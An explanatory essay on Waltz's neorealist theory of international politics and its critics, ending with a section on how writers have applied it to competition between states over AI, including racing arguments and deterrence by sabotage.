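# Waltz's neorealism and competition over artificial intelligence

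## How Waltz defined the structure of international politics in 1979

Neorealism, or structural realism, is a theory of international politics. Its central claim is that the arrangement of the state system, rather than the character of the states in it, explains why arms races, shifting alliances, and wars among the strongest powers keep recurring. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1924–2013), who taught at Berkeley and Columbia, set out the theory in *Theory of International Politics* in 1979. Writers on artificial intelligence have since used it to explain why governments treat the technology as a means of competing for national power.

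In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), Waltz sorted explanations of war into three groups. The first finds the cause in human nature or particular leaders, the second in the internal makeup of states, and the third in the state system itself, where no higher authority stops states from fighting. Lenin's explanation belongs to the second group, because he traced war to capitalist countries' need for new markets. Waltz thought then that a full account of war needed all three, but his 1979 theory covers only the state system.

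Waltz's theory also belongs to an older tradition, political realism. Keohane (1986), in *Realism, Neorealism and the Study of World Politics*, finds three assumptions in that tradition from Thucydides onward: states are the units that matter, they seek power, and they act in broadly rational ways. Many earlier realists had explained the search for power by human nature, but Waltz dropped that explanation. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz (1988) denied that an innate lust for power could be a sufficient cause of war, and argued that theorists must add the effects of structure to what earlier realists had written about states.

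### Why the attributes of states are not enough

Waltz called a theory reductionist if it tries to understand a whole by studying its parts. In his view, most theories of international politics were reductionist, including many whose authors talked a great deal about "systems". Ruggie (1983) explains in *Continuity and Transformation in the World Polity*, a long review of the book, that these authors used "system" to mean the sum of what states are like and what they do to each other. Waltz wrote that a system conceived this way is "all product and is not at all productive", meaning that it has no effects of its own.

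Waltz argued that structure must have effects because the outcomes of international politics had stayed much the same over the centuries, even though states had changed their forms of government, purposes and alliances, and weapons had changed beyond recognition. If the causes lay inside states, he reasoned, different kinds of state should have produced different kinds of international politics. Since they had not, he concluded that something must be acting on all states alike.

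How much this proves depends on how constant the outcomes are, which depends on how closely one looks. Great powers have fought wars for a very long time, but the frequency of those wars and the issues at stake have varied enormously. Waltz was content with the general description because he wanted to explain the broad pattern.

### The market analogy

Waltz took from microeconomics a model of how an arrangement can have effects of its own. In an economy of many small firms, each owner wants a profit, and none sets out to create a market. Their separate buying and selling creates one anyway, with a price that nobody chose. That price then constrains every owner. An owner who charges more loses customers, and when a competitor finds a cheaper way to make the same goods, the others must match it or close. Competition therefore lowers prices for buyers, although no seller wanted to lower them.

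The number of firms also affects prices. Two large firms can watch each other and adjust their prices in a way that a thousand small ones cannot, so an economist can infer something about prices from the number of firms, without knowing anything about the people who run them.

Waltz argued that the international system arises in the same way. States pursue their own interests, and their actions together produce a system that none of them designed and that then limits what each can do. In Ruggie's summary, the system "interposes itself between their intentions and the outcomes of their actions". For example, two governments may each arm only to feel safer and both end up less safe.

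Waltz's analogy between states and firms is inexact in at least two ways. Firms compete under laws that a government enforces, and states do not, as Waltz stressed. Firms also fail often, while states rarely disappear. Waltz cited this difference as evidence of how durable states are, but it also weakens the analogy. The threat of bankruptcy is a large part of what disciplines firms, whereas a state can survive decades of bad choices.

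Where economists assume that firms maximize profit, Waltz assumed that states seek, at a minimum, to survive. Beyond that, their aims may range from conquest to being left alone. He knew that some states have preferred to merge with others, but he argued that a theory's assumptions need not be literally true. Economists know that managers often do something other than maximize profit, and they keep the assumption if it helps to explain prices. Assuming that states seek survival is useful because a state must exist to pursue any other goal, and because much follows from the assumption.

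This view of theory is common in economics. Keohane, drawing on the political scientist Timothy McKeown, accepted that every theory simplifies, but added that a theory with unrealistic premises may be inferior to its competitors if it neither predicts what states do nor helps us understand how they choose.

### The three parts of a structure

Waltz used "structure" to mean how the units of a political system stand in relation to one another, leaving out what they are like and how they interact. He defined it by the principle that orders the system, the functions of its different units, and the distribution of capabilities among them.

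Describing the structure of domestic politics requires all three elements. A country's political system is a hierarchy, in which some people have authority to command and others a duty to obey. Its parts have different jobs, so courts do not collect taxes and armies do not pass laws. Capabilities also vary, for instance between a strong executive and a weak one.

International politics has a different ordering principle, anarchy, which means the absence of any authority above states. It does not mean chaos or constant war. From anarchy and the wish to survive, Waltz derived self-help, the condition in which each state must provide for its own survival because no one else can be relied on to do so. Laid out in steps, the reasoning is roughly this:

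1. No authority above states has the power to protect them or to enforce the promises they make to each other.
2. Every state wants at least to survive.
3. A state therefore cannot count on anyone else to take care of it.
4. So each state will try to put itself in a position to take care of itself.

In Waltz's theory, states can still cooperate under anarchy. They sign treaties and trade, but they consider how much they come to depend on others and how their gains compare with those of other states, known as relative gains.

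Self-help is also why Waltz left the functions of the units out of his definition of international structure. In a domestic economy, a town can give up growing food and make steel because the law protects its purchases of food from elsewhere. A state that gave up making weapons because a neighbour made them better would depend on that neighbour's goodwill to survive. Each state therefore tries to do for itself most of what other states do, including taxing, policing, legislating and defending its territory. Waltz called states "like units" in this sense. Luxembourg and the United States have the same basic tasks and differ mainly in their ability to perform them. If every unit has the same functions, listing those functions doesn't help distinguish one international system from another.

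The two remaining elements of structure are anarchy and the distribution of capabilities, or how the means of power are spread across states. Anarchy has lasted as long as the modern state system, so in practice only the distribution of capabilities varies. Waltz described this distribution by polarity, the number of great powers. A system with two great powers is bipolar, and one with more is multipolar.

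### Which units count

Waltz accepted that world politics included actors other than states. Multinational companies were already large in the 1970s, and several scholars had concluded that a theory centred on states was out of date. In reply, Waltz again compared international politics to a market. Economists define an oligopoly by its few major firms, even when hundreds of small ones surround them, and he proposed to define the international system by its major states in the same way. Companies may operate across borders for years with little interference, but states set the rules and can rewrite them when the stakes are high enough.

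Waltz said that a theory built around states would need replacing if non-state actors came to rival or surpass the great powers, not just a few minor states. This demanding test bears on the largest AI companies. Its merit is that it depends on an organisation's capability, which one can at least try to measure, rather than on how much news the organisation makes.

Counting the great powers requires ranking states, and Waltz ranked them by their combined standing in population and territory, resources, economic capability, military strength, and political stability and competence. Excelling in only one of these does not make a state a great power. Waltz objected to ranking economic and military power separately because states use economic means for military ends and military means for economic ends.

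Waltz offered no formula for combining the items. He thought that identifying the great powers of any period was an empirical question that common sense could usually answer, as it could in 1979, when the United States and the Soviet Union were far ahead of everyone else. The method is less helpful when a state is very strong on some items and weak on others, because Waltz did not say how much weight to give an economy relative to an army.

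Alliances do not affect Waltz's count of great powers. Europe had split into two opposed coalitions before 1914, but it remained multipolar because each coalition contained several great powers that could in principle have left it. Ruggie reports that, for Waltz, multipolarity lasted three centuries even though different states became great powers over that time, and the Second World War was the only war in modern history to turn a multipolar system into a bipolar one.

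### What the theory leaves unexplained

Waltz insisted that his theory was one of international politics, not foreign policy. A theory of foreign policy would explain why a particular government made a particular decision, which requires knowing about its leaders, institutions and domestic quarrels. Waltz's theory covers the pressures on all states in a similar position and the outcomes that tend to result. He compared expecting it to explain a particular move by a state to expecting the theory of gravity to explain the path of a falling leaf, which also depends on the wind.

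Mearsheimer (2009) points out in *Reckless States and Realism* that Waltz rejected the assumption that states act rationally. Waltz relied instead on competition. If some states do well, others will copy them or fall behind, whether or not anyone has reasoned it through. The theory can therefore hold even if states often act foolishly, but it gives an observer little basis for forecasting what a particular state will do next.

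Technology also falls outside structure. In his 1986 response to his critics, Waltz named the two biggest changes in international politics since the Second World War. The first was a structural change, the shift from many great powers to two. The second was the arrival of nuclear weapons, which he placed at the level of the units because they changed what some states could do to others but left states still responsible for their own safety. Great powers had historically fought more wars than minor states, but nuclear weapons had made war among the strongest so dangerous that fighting had become, in his phrase, "the privilege of poor and weak states".

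The example is awkward for Waltz because, by his own account, a change in military technology had "much diminished a structural effect". He saw no contradiction, since he defined a system as a structure plus interacting units and had never claimed that structure explained everything. But when a new technology works against the effects of structure, knowing the structure may not be enough to predict which will prevail.

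### Ruggie and the Middle Ages

Ruggie admired the book but argued that a definition of structure limited to anarchy and the distribution of capabilities could not describe the change from medieval to modern Europe. Medieval Europe was an anarchy by Waltz's own account, since neither pope nor emperor ruled it. Yet it differed profoundly from the Europe of sovereign states, and a different distribution of power among the units does not capture that difference.

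In the Middle Ages, rights of rule overlapped. Ruggie takes an example from the historian Joseph Strayer, in which a king of France might write on the same day to the count of Flanders, his vassal; the count of Luxembourg, a prince of the Empire who drew a pension from the French crown; and the king of Sicily, a French prince who ruled a sovereign state. Several lords could hold title to the same land, and the line between domestic and foreign affairs meant little. Modern states, by contrast, claim exclusive authority inside fixed borders, much as owners of private property claim the right to keep others out.

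Ruggie concluded that Waltz had misread the sociological term "differentiation", which should refer to the principle that separates units from one another, whatever tasks they perform. Differentiation in that sense belongs in the definition of international structure. It has changed at least once, from overlapping rights to sovereignty, and could change again.

Waltz answered Ruggie by returning to Émile Durkheim, the French sociologist on whom both relied. Durkheim distinguished simple societies, whose segments resemble each other and could get by alone, from complex ones, whose members do different jobs and need each other. For Durkheim, a society's structure changes when it moves from resemblance to a division of labour. Waltz argued that the reordering of property and authority Ruggie described was important but brought no such change, because political units still had to look after themselves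 and none could safely specialize. He added that people often wrongly assume that any change with wide repercussions is structural.

Waltz probably has the stronger argument about Durkheim, but he is less convincing on history. Ruggie objected that Waltz's definition has no place for the rise of the sovereign state, which is true if that rise changed neither the ordering principle nor the distribution of capabilities. Ruggie's evidence also raises a problem that he did not press in this form. In medieval Europe, cities, trade leagues and even universities were legitimate political actors for some purposes, alongside kings and the papacy. They were hardly like units, yet they coexisted under anarchy for centuries. So anarchy may not push units towards sameness unless they are already something like modern states. Waltz could accept this by limiting his theory to the modern system, without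 much weakening his account of great-power politics.

### Wendt and the meaning of anarchy

Alexander Wendt raised a deeper objection, to the step from anarchy to self-help. *Anarchy is what States Make of it* (Wendt, 1992) argues that self-help is an institution that states have built up through their dealings with one another, and that it does not follow from anarchy either logically or causally. Wendt did not dispute that the states of his day lived in a competitive self-help world.

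Wendt pointed out that states respond to what another state's power means to them as well as to how much power it has. American military strength means something different to Canada than to Cuba, though both are weak neighbours of the United States. British missiles did not alarm the United States as Soviet missiles did. Anarchy and the distribution of capabilities are the same within each pair, so they cannot explain these differences. Wendt attributed them to what he called the structure of identity and interest, the shared understandings by which states identify their friends and enemies.

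Wendt also used Waltz's earlier work to criticize his 1979 theory. In 1959 Waltz had treated anarchy as a permissive cause, writing that "wars occur because there is nothing to prevent them". On that view, the reasons for starting wars lie in human nature or domestic politics. By 1979 anarchy seemed to generate competition by itself. Wendt thought the earlier position was right. Two states meeting for the first time would have no reason to presume the worst, and whether they became rivals would depend on how they treated each other from then on. E-International Relations' *An Ontological Review of Wendt’s ‘Anarchy Is What States Make of It’* objects that this imagined first meeting, supposedly free of any social background, already makes assumptions about the actors.

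Realists reply that a prudent state will keep some means of defending itself even if every state is currently content. A government can only infer another's intentions from words and conduct, which a state with aggressive plans has every reason to fake. Even a correct judgement can become outdated, because leaders die and lose elections, and a friendly neighbour can turn unfriendly faster than a country can build an army. Trusting an aggressive neighbour may also lead to conquest, with no authority to appeal to afterwards, which is worse than the money and goodwill wasted by distrusting a peaceful one.

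This restores the step from anarchy to self-help, but in a weaker form. Uncertainty gives a state reason to take precautions, but how many it takes depends on how likely it thinks an attack is. It bases that estimate on history, conduct and reputation, the factors Wendt emphasizes. Canada cannot be certain of American intentions, but it has lived beside a vastly stronger country for generations without arming itself as though an invasion were likely. A realist who attributes this to Canada's inability to win such a war must still explain why Cuba, also far weaker than the United States, armed itself against an American invasion.

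## What the theory predicts, and how the predictions fared up to 2013

In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz gave two reasons for expecting states to limit their cooperation, even when both sides would profit.

According to Waltz, an insecure state considering cooperation has to ask "Who will gain more?" A partner that takes two-thirds of the benefit, for example, may use its larger share to damage or destroy the other state. The insecure state has reason to worry even if it suspects no such plan today, because its partner's intentions may change.

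Fear of dependence also keeps states from specializing. Waltz thought that states respond by trying to control what they depend on or by depending on less, and he traced both imperial conquest and drives for self-sufficiency to this fear. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), he gave the example of Japan, where rumours about North Korea's nuclear programme had made the government painfully aware that it had no observation satellites. Japan launched its first in 2003.

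The wider record on dependence is mixed. In his 1988 article, Waltz observed that the United States and the Soviet Union, both of continental size, relied less on the outside world and on each other than earlier great powers had. He thought this helped keep the peace by giving them less to quarrel over. The United States and China did not follow this pattern. By 2013 they were exchanging more than $500 billion of goods a year, although each already planned its forces with the other in mind. A defender of Waltz could plausibly answer that the United States could be careless about whom it depended on because it had no equal, but a similar answer could excuse almost any result.

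### Relative gains in numbers

Suppose one state has 100 units of capability and its rival has 80. A proposed deal would give the leader 10 more units and the rival 20 more. Both would be better off, at 110 and 100, but the leader's advantage would fall from 20 to 10. Whether the leader should sign depends on how much it cares about the size of its lead.

The political scientist Joseph Grieco wrote a formula for this in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), a reply to scholars such as Keohane and Robert Axelrod. They accepted that international politics is anarchic but argued that self-interested states could still cooperate, with some help from international institutions. They reasoned from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both do badly if both cheat. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the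 Point* (2024), a post on the political scientist Steven Miller's website, gives a version in which each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both cheat. Over three rounds, each player loses 3 if both always cooperate and 15 if both always cheat, so players who expect to keep meeting have a reason to cooperate.

Grieco objected that this reasoning assumes states care only about their own scores. He proposed instead that the value of a deal to a state is

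U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is the rival's gain, and k is the weight the state puts on the gap between them. Grieco held that k is always above zero, even among allies. For the leader in the example, U is 10 − k(20 − 10), or 10 − 10k. If it accepts any deal with a U above zero, it accepts this one only when k is below 1. With a trusted partner and a k of 0.2 the deal is worth 8. With a feared rival and a k of 1.5 it is worth −5, and the leader turns down a free gain of 10. The follower's U is 20 + 10k, so it would sign in either case.

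In *Neo-institutional realism*, Lieshout (1992) supplied the rule that a state accepts an arrangement when U is above zero, which Grieco had not stated. Lieshout also noticed that the formula allows more cooperation than Grieco's text, which says that a state will refuse, leave or sharply limit an arrangement if its partners gain relatively more. For example, when k is 0.7, a state that gains 25 while its partner gains 60 has a U of 0.5, so it accepts despite the gap of 35.

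Lieshout also objected that Grieco had ignored what happens if there is no deal, and this seems the more serious problem. Suppose the follower in the example could get its 20 from another country. If the leader refused the deal, it would gain nothing while its rival gained 20, giving it a U of −20k. That is worse than the 10 − 10k it would get by signing, for every value of k. So even a leader that cared a great deal about its lead should sign.

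Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but argued that it matters much less among more than two. Adding a third state to the example shows roughly why. This state has capabilities of 90 and takes no part in the deal. The leader's advantage over its partner still shrinks from 20 to 10, but its advantage over the outsider grows from 10 to 20. If the leader worries equally about both, its rivals gain 10 on average, the same as its own gain, so U is 10 whatever the value of k.

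In a two-power rivalry, the leader worries more about its rival than about other states. After a Soviet gain in 1980, for example, a larger lead over Belgium would have done little to reassure American officials. Snidal's result therefore leaves Waltz's argument strongest where there are two great powers. Waltz had made a similar point in 1988, when he wrote that each side in such a contest easily takes the other's loss for its own gain. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), an exchange in the *American Political Science Review*, Grieco charged that Snidal's assumptions had let him avoid the realist case. Snidal replied with a further proof that his result did not depend on those assumptions.

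*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) presents a model in which a change in the constraints that states face can change how much they care about relative gains, even if what they want stays the same. The most important constraint is how much a state would lose by using force. When that loss is small enough to make force an option, a state that falls behind today may suffer an attack tomorrow, so it watches the gap in gains closely. When the loss is too large, the stronger state cannot do much with its lead, and cooperation becomes feasible again.

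Miller's post defends this approach with a comparison from economics. A firm behaves differently as a monopolist than it does among many competitors, but economists do not conclude that its desire for profit has changed. Powell's method is closer to Waltz's than Grieco's is, since Waltz also started from a simple motive, survival, and tried to derive the rest from the situation. For a two-power rivalry, Powell's method implies that the number of powers alone does not determine whether they cooperate. Two rivals for whom war would be unbearably destructive should be able to make deals that two rivals facing less destructive wars would refuse. Grieco called Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other reasons why states care about who gains more.

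In 2000, Waltz disputed Axelrod's claim that states cooperate more readily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time. He agreed that a long future helps where an authority protects everyone, but argued that under anarchy it gives states longer to worry about who is catching up. He pointed to 1914, when Germany feared the growth of Russian industry and population, France and Britain feared the growth of Germany, and Britain also feared the German navy.

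### Balancing and bandwagoning

Refusing deals is only one way to respond to a stronger rival. Waltz expected states to balance against it, either internally, by building up their own economies and armed forces, or externally, by finding allies and weakening the rival's alliances.

When there are several great powers, they use both methods, and allies can be dangerous. In 1914, on Waltz's account, Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary into war because its ally's collapse would have left it alone in the middle of Europe. Russia was tied to France in the same way. When there are only two great powers, neither has an ally so strong that losing it would be fatal. When Britain and France attacked Egypt in 1956 to regain control of the Suez Canal, the United States opposed them and put heavy financial pressure on Britain without endangering itself.

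States in a two-power system therefore rely mainly on internal balancing. Waltz thought this an advantage, because a government can judge its own strength better than whether a coalition will hold together. The typical mistake of two rivals is to overreact, which wastes money on arms and may lead to limited wars. When there are several great powers, they are more likely to miscalculate, which Waltz considered worse because it can lead to great wars.

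Waltz had to explain why states would balance against the stronger side rather than bandwagon, or join it. People often bandwagon in domestic politics. Once a party has picked its candidate for president, most of the losers endorse the winner, who may give them jobs and will not threaten their lives. A state that helps the strongest power win has no such assurance, because it has strengthened a power that may later turn on it. Waltz argued that secondary states join the weaker side if they are free to choose. He conceded in 2000 that many are not, and that they "jump on the wagon only later to wish they could fall off".

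Waltz inferred that states want first of all to keep their position in the system and do not try to maximize power, because a state that is too weak invites attack and one that is too strong leads others to arm and form alliances against it. Mearsheimer takes Waltz's assumptions to imply that states will aim to be somewhat stronger than their potential rivals, because being stronger improves their odds of survival, though it doesn't guarantee it.

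Mearsheimer's own theory, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), is more pessimistic. No state can know how much power it will need against future rivals, so he argues that a great power does best to get as much as it can, and ideally to dominate its region. His theory is called offensive realism, and Waltz's is called defensive realism. In the worked example, a defensive realist leader would ask whether a lead of 10 was still enough to keep the state safe, while an offensive realist would hold out for terms that widened the lead.

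Waltz and Mearsheimer disagreed mainly about whether states gain from expansion. Waltz's examples were Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler, each of whom provoked a coalition that defeated him. Mearsheimer's best counterexample is the United States, which came to dominate the Western Hemisphere in the nineteenth century without provoking such a coalition. Having an ocean on either side helped the United States, and it is hard to know how much to infer from a single case.

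### Emulation

Competition also leads states to copy their successful rivals, and Waltz's main example is military. Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and, with its German allies, defeated France in 1870–71. Observers gave much of the credit to the Prussian general staff, a permanent body of trained officers who planned campaigns and railway timetables in peacetime. The major continental powers and Japan soon copied it.

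Britain and the United States did not create general staffs at first, which Waltz explained by saying that they stood outside the immediate competition. Both created them in the early 1900s, after the Boer War and the Spanish-American War had exposed their poor planning. This fits his argument fairly well, though the shock came from wars against weaker opponents and not from a stronger rival.

Waltz thought states also emulate each other in diplomacy. The Bolsheviks despised diplomatic customs when they took power in Russia in 1917, and Trotsky expected to issue a few revolutionary proclamations and close the foreign ministry. But in 1922 Lenin sent a well-dressed foreign minister, Georgy Chicherin, to a conference in Genoa and advised him to avoid big words. Chicherin secured a treaty with Germany, an ideological enemy that was nearly as isolated as Soviet Russia.

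### The difficulty of testing the theory

The explanation for Britain and the United States could be used for any state that does not copy the leader. An analyst can attribute copying to competition and explain a failure to copy by saying that the state was outside the competition. Unless the analyst can tell beforehand which states are inside it, no failure to copy will count against Waltz.

Waltz admitted a good deal of this. He wrote in 1979 that the theory's predictions are indeterminate. It predicts that balances of power will form, but only in a loose and shifting sense, so hardly any distribution of power clearly contradicts it. States also act for domestic reasons, which the theory leaves out. He suggested looking for hard cases, in which states behave as the theory predicts despite strong reasons of their own not to. The Bolsheviks' conversion to ordinary diplomacy is such a case,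 and a better one than the copying of Prussia, because most generals readily imitate a winning army.

Others tried to test the theory by counting how often states had balanced and how often they had bandwagoned. In 2000 Waltz dismissed this as "the numerical fallacy". He expected a strong tendency among major states to balance when they have to, but did not expect most states to do so most of the time. This is a fair reading of the theory, but it makes the theory even harder to refute. Poland's entry into NATO in 1999, for example, could count as bandwagoning with the United States or as balancing against Russia, which was weaker but much closer. Waltz gave no rule for choosing between these descriptions.

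The end of the Cold War should have been a clearer test. Waltz had written in 1988 that the conflict would last as long as the two-power structure did, and in 2000 he claimed that events had proved him right. But the hostility faded while both great powers still existed. The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989 and Germany reunited in October 1990, while the Soviet Union survived until December 1991. Waltz's account of Soviet motives is stronger. He pointed out that the reformers were old party officials trying to repair the economy to preserve their country's position in the world, which is internal balancing, even though it failed.

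### The missing balance after 1991

The hardest case for the theory came when the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States with no equal. Waltz had argued that states balance against concentrated power, and power was now more concentrated than at any time in modern history. Yet no coalition formed against the United States. Germany and Japan remained its allies, and neither built nuclear weapons.

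William Wohlforth explained this in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) by the size and breadth of the American lead. Earlier leading states had been ahead in some respects and behind in others, whereas the United States was far ahead in economic, military and technological strength at once. Oceans also separate the United States from the other strong states, which are close to one another, so any of them that tried to catch up would alarm its neighbours long before it threatened the United States. Wohlforth therefore expected American predominance to last for decades. His explanation uses Waltz's own concepts of capabilities and self-help, but it implies that beyond some concentration of power, states will not balance because opposing the leader would do them more harm than good.

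In his reply, Waltz conceded that balancing had been slow. He explained that earlier great wars had left several great powers that could quickly form a new balance, whereas the Cold War had left only one. He still considered a system with one great power the least durable kind, because dominant powers exhaust themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad, and because even a restrained one worries weaker states, which cannot be sure how it will behave later. He maintained that a new balance would form, though theory could not predict when.

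A theory can reasonably predict an event without saying when it will happen, just as a geologist may know that a fault will slip without knowing the year. But geologists can measure the strain building up, and Waltz offered no comparable measure, so a century without balancing would be as consistent with what he wrote as a decade without it. He also made claims about timing despite his own restriction. In the same article he wrote that a world of several great powers was developing "before our eyes", that the American attempt to prevent it would fail in "the not very long run", and that Japan's reluctance to acquire nuclear weapons would fade along with the generation that remembered the war.

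These predictions are more useful than the general one because they can be checked. By 2013, the year Waltz died, Japan still had no nuclear weapons. The European Union still had no common army, though Waltz had expected little of the Union unless Germany grew impatient and led a coalition. He did better on China. He had written that it would become a great power almost without trying if it stayed united and competently governed, and that its economy could keep growing at 7 to 9 percent a year for another decade or more. China's economy grew faster than that for most of the decade, and in 2010 it overtook Japan's as the world's second largest. China was also modernizing its forces quickly, although the United States still spent roughly three times as much on its own.

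In 2013, China was slowly starting to balance the United States by building up its own power, and it was the only country large enough to do so alone. Waltz's supporters could count this as confirmation, but it fits Wohlforth's account about equally well, since he too had expected a balance to return after a long delay. Neither side could easily explain from structure alone why Japan, which was China's neighbor and richer than China in 2000, chose to keep relying on American protection.

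### Nuclear weapons and the value of an advantage

Waltz believed that nuclear weapons had changed what states need to compare. With conventional weapons, he wrote in 1988, a country's safety depends on how its forces, strategy, economy and leaders compare with those of its rivals, so it must keep making the comparison. He called nuclear weapons absolute because once a state has a second-strike capability, meaning that enough weapons to destroy an attacker's cities would survive a surprise attack, additional weapons neither make it safer nor increase the threat to anyone else.

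Waltz argued that nuclear weapons can deter an attacker who is not certain of retaliation. In a conventional war, a government can sensibly attack if it thinks it will probably win. Against a nuclear power, it would have to be sure of success, because even a small chance of retaliation puts everything at risk. Leaders who have to ask whether they would lose one city or two stop thinking about running risks.

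Waltz held that two countries are at parity when both can retaliate, whatever the size of their arsenals. He applied this to China in 2000. By his figures, China had five to seven missiles that could hit almost any American target and a dozen or more that could reach the west coast. The American arsenal was vastly larger, but he doubted that any president would risk Seattle, San Francisco and San Diego in the hope that the United States had found every Chinese missile on the ground.

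Powell's argument about the cost of force leads to a similar conclusion. If neither state in the worked example can attack the other and survive, a fall in the leader's advantage from 20 to 10 puts it in very little danger, and k ought to be small. Rivals that can each reliably retaliate should be more willing to accept deals from which the other side gains more.

The United States and the Soviet Union did not act as though they believed this. They kept adding to their arsenals long after both could retaliate, until the world held more than 60,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. Waltz called this a puzzle whose solution lay inside the two countries, which is a large concession from someone who explained arms races by the structure of the international system. The buildup can also be explained without domestic politics. Waltz's argument holds only as long as no state can destroy its rival's weapons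 before they are launched, and a government cannot be sure that this will remain true. If a rival might learn to track submarines or intercept missiles, its progress is the most dangerous kind of relative gain, and a prudent government will keep measuring such gains.

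## How writers applied the theory to AI

Many analysts expect AI to produce gains of this kind. Waltz did not write about AI, so later writers made the neorealist argument for an AI race by combining several of his claims with some of their own.

Writers who apply the theory to AI broadly argue that AI raises a state's economic and military capability. A rival cannot know how the state will use that capability, now or in the future, so it sees a growing gap as a threat. It responds by building its own AI and copying whatever the leader does well. Both might be better off if they held back together, but each fears that the other would cheat or gain more from the bargain.

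### What comes from Waltz

The rival's suspicion, its response and the fear of unequal gains all come from *Theory of International Politics*. A 2026 article on AI governance, *Global, selective, or both?*, cites an example that fits the theory with little adaptation. The US National Security Commission on AI argued that the United States could not safely give up autonomous weapons while its enemies kept them.

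Waltz did not include technology among the items by which he ranked states, so in his terms AI matters through its effects on the items he did include, such as the economy and the armed forces. The OpenAI paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with senior national security leaders and traces AI's effects on deterrence and the use of force, on the resources behind national power, and on how well states understand and adapt to their surroundings. AI could also change how much each of Waltz's items matters. A large population adds to a state's strength mainly because people work and fight. If AI systems did much of that work, a small country with enough computer chips might match the output of a large one.

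Waltz's idea that states copy their rivals' successful practices also fits AI less well than it seems. European armies adopted the Prussian general staff after it had helped to win two wars. A government racing to build a kind of AI that nobody has yet built is acting on a forecast, and Waltz's account of emulation does not explain why the government should believe it.

### What the writers on AI added

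Waltz does not support the claim that AI alone can change a state's rank, since he held that excelling in one respect does not make a state a great power. A defender of the claim can answer that AI, unlike oil or a large navy, would improve everything else a state does. That may be right, but it is a prediction about technology and cannot be derived from international anarchy.

Waltz also did not hold that the first state to acquire a new technology wins decisively. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, argued that an American advocate of racing has to show that AI could give a superpower a "decisive strategic advantage," the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. The advocate must also show that the United States could get this advantage soon enough to justify the cost, that the world would be better for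 it, and that racing would remain the best policy once China reacts, perhaps by starting a similar project or by attacking first.

Mateusz doubts that the United States could get such a lead in time, and points out that it failed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq against far weaker opponents. The comparison is imperfect because the United States was trying to remake or prop up governments in those wars, whereas advocates of racing mostly have in mind disarming or intimidating a rival. Still, China is much closer to the United States in power than any of those opponents were, so AI would have to widen the gap enormously.

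The best-known calls to win the AI race came in two essays from 2024, *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain "robust military superiority" and offer the benefits of AI to countries that support the coalition.

Waltz would not have given this advice. He expected states to balance against a leader, and a leader close to dominating everyone would worry even its friends. A decisive advantage could leave the others unable to balance, which is Wohlforth's argument about the 1990s taken much further. But a state that could impose its will on all others would be an authority above them, so anarchy would end and Waltz's theory would no longer apply. The theory would still apply until then. In 1979 Waltz wrote that the prospect of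 a world government would invite states to prepare for "world civil war", because the more power the centre holds, the harder states will struggle to control it. If he was right, states would have the strongest reason to fight over a decisive lead in AI just before anyone had one.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Maurizio Tinnirello's *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* (2018) was an early attempt to apply realism to advanced AI. It considered proposals to develop AI for the good of everyone, including Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should serve all humanity, alongside the strong likelihood that states will use AI for war. Offensive realism makes such proposals look weak because it gives no state a reason to stop at equality in AI.

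*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts closer to Waltz. It argues that states want to preserve their relative power because of anarchy, not because they want to dominate. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

*Superintelligence Strategy* also argues that one state could win decisively. It defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which could speed up every kind of military research. Superintelligence might produce a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure, giving its owner great power over rivals without touching their nuclear forces. It might also find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or stop incoming missiles, and so remove a rival's ability to retaliate. The paper calls the resulting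 position a "strategic monopoly".

"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance rather than wait for it to succeed. A state could secretly degrade the long computation that trains an AI model, or bomb the datacentre where it runs. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and argues that it already roughly describes relations between the AI powers. To keep it stable, the paper recommends that states tell rivals in advance how a confrontation would escalate, build datacentres far from cities, and let other states see some of what happens inside them.

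MAIM is a kind of balancing, though it works by weakening the rival directly. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is less convincing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone would notice. Under MAIM, a state must spot a dangerous project before it succeeds and persuade its rival that it will act on intelligence that may be ambiguous. Governments would also have to keep measuring each other's progress, which Waltz thought nuclear weapons had made unnecessary.

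The historical precedents offer little support either. Hendrycks and his co-authors recall that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and that American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack happened. Israel did attack an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons. By Waltz's reasoning, even a small chance of nuclear retaliation should make a government hesitate to bomb a datacentre in China or the United States. Covert sabotage carries less risk, but it may only delay a project.

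### Whether a lead would endanger a nuclear rival

In September 2025 RAND, an American research organization, published five papers it had commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) considers how a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect relations between states. AGI here means, roughly, a system that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people.

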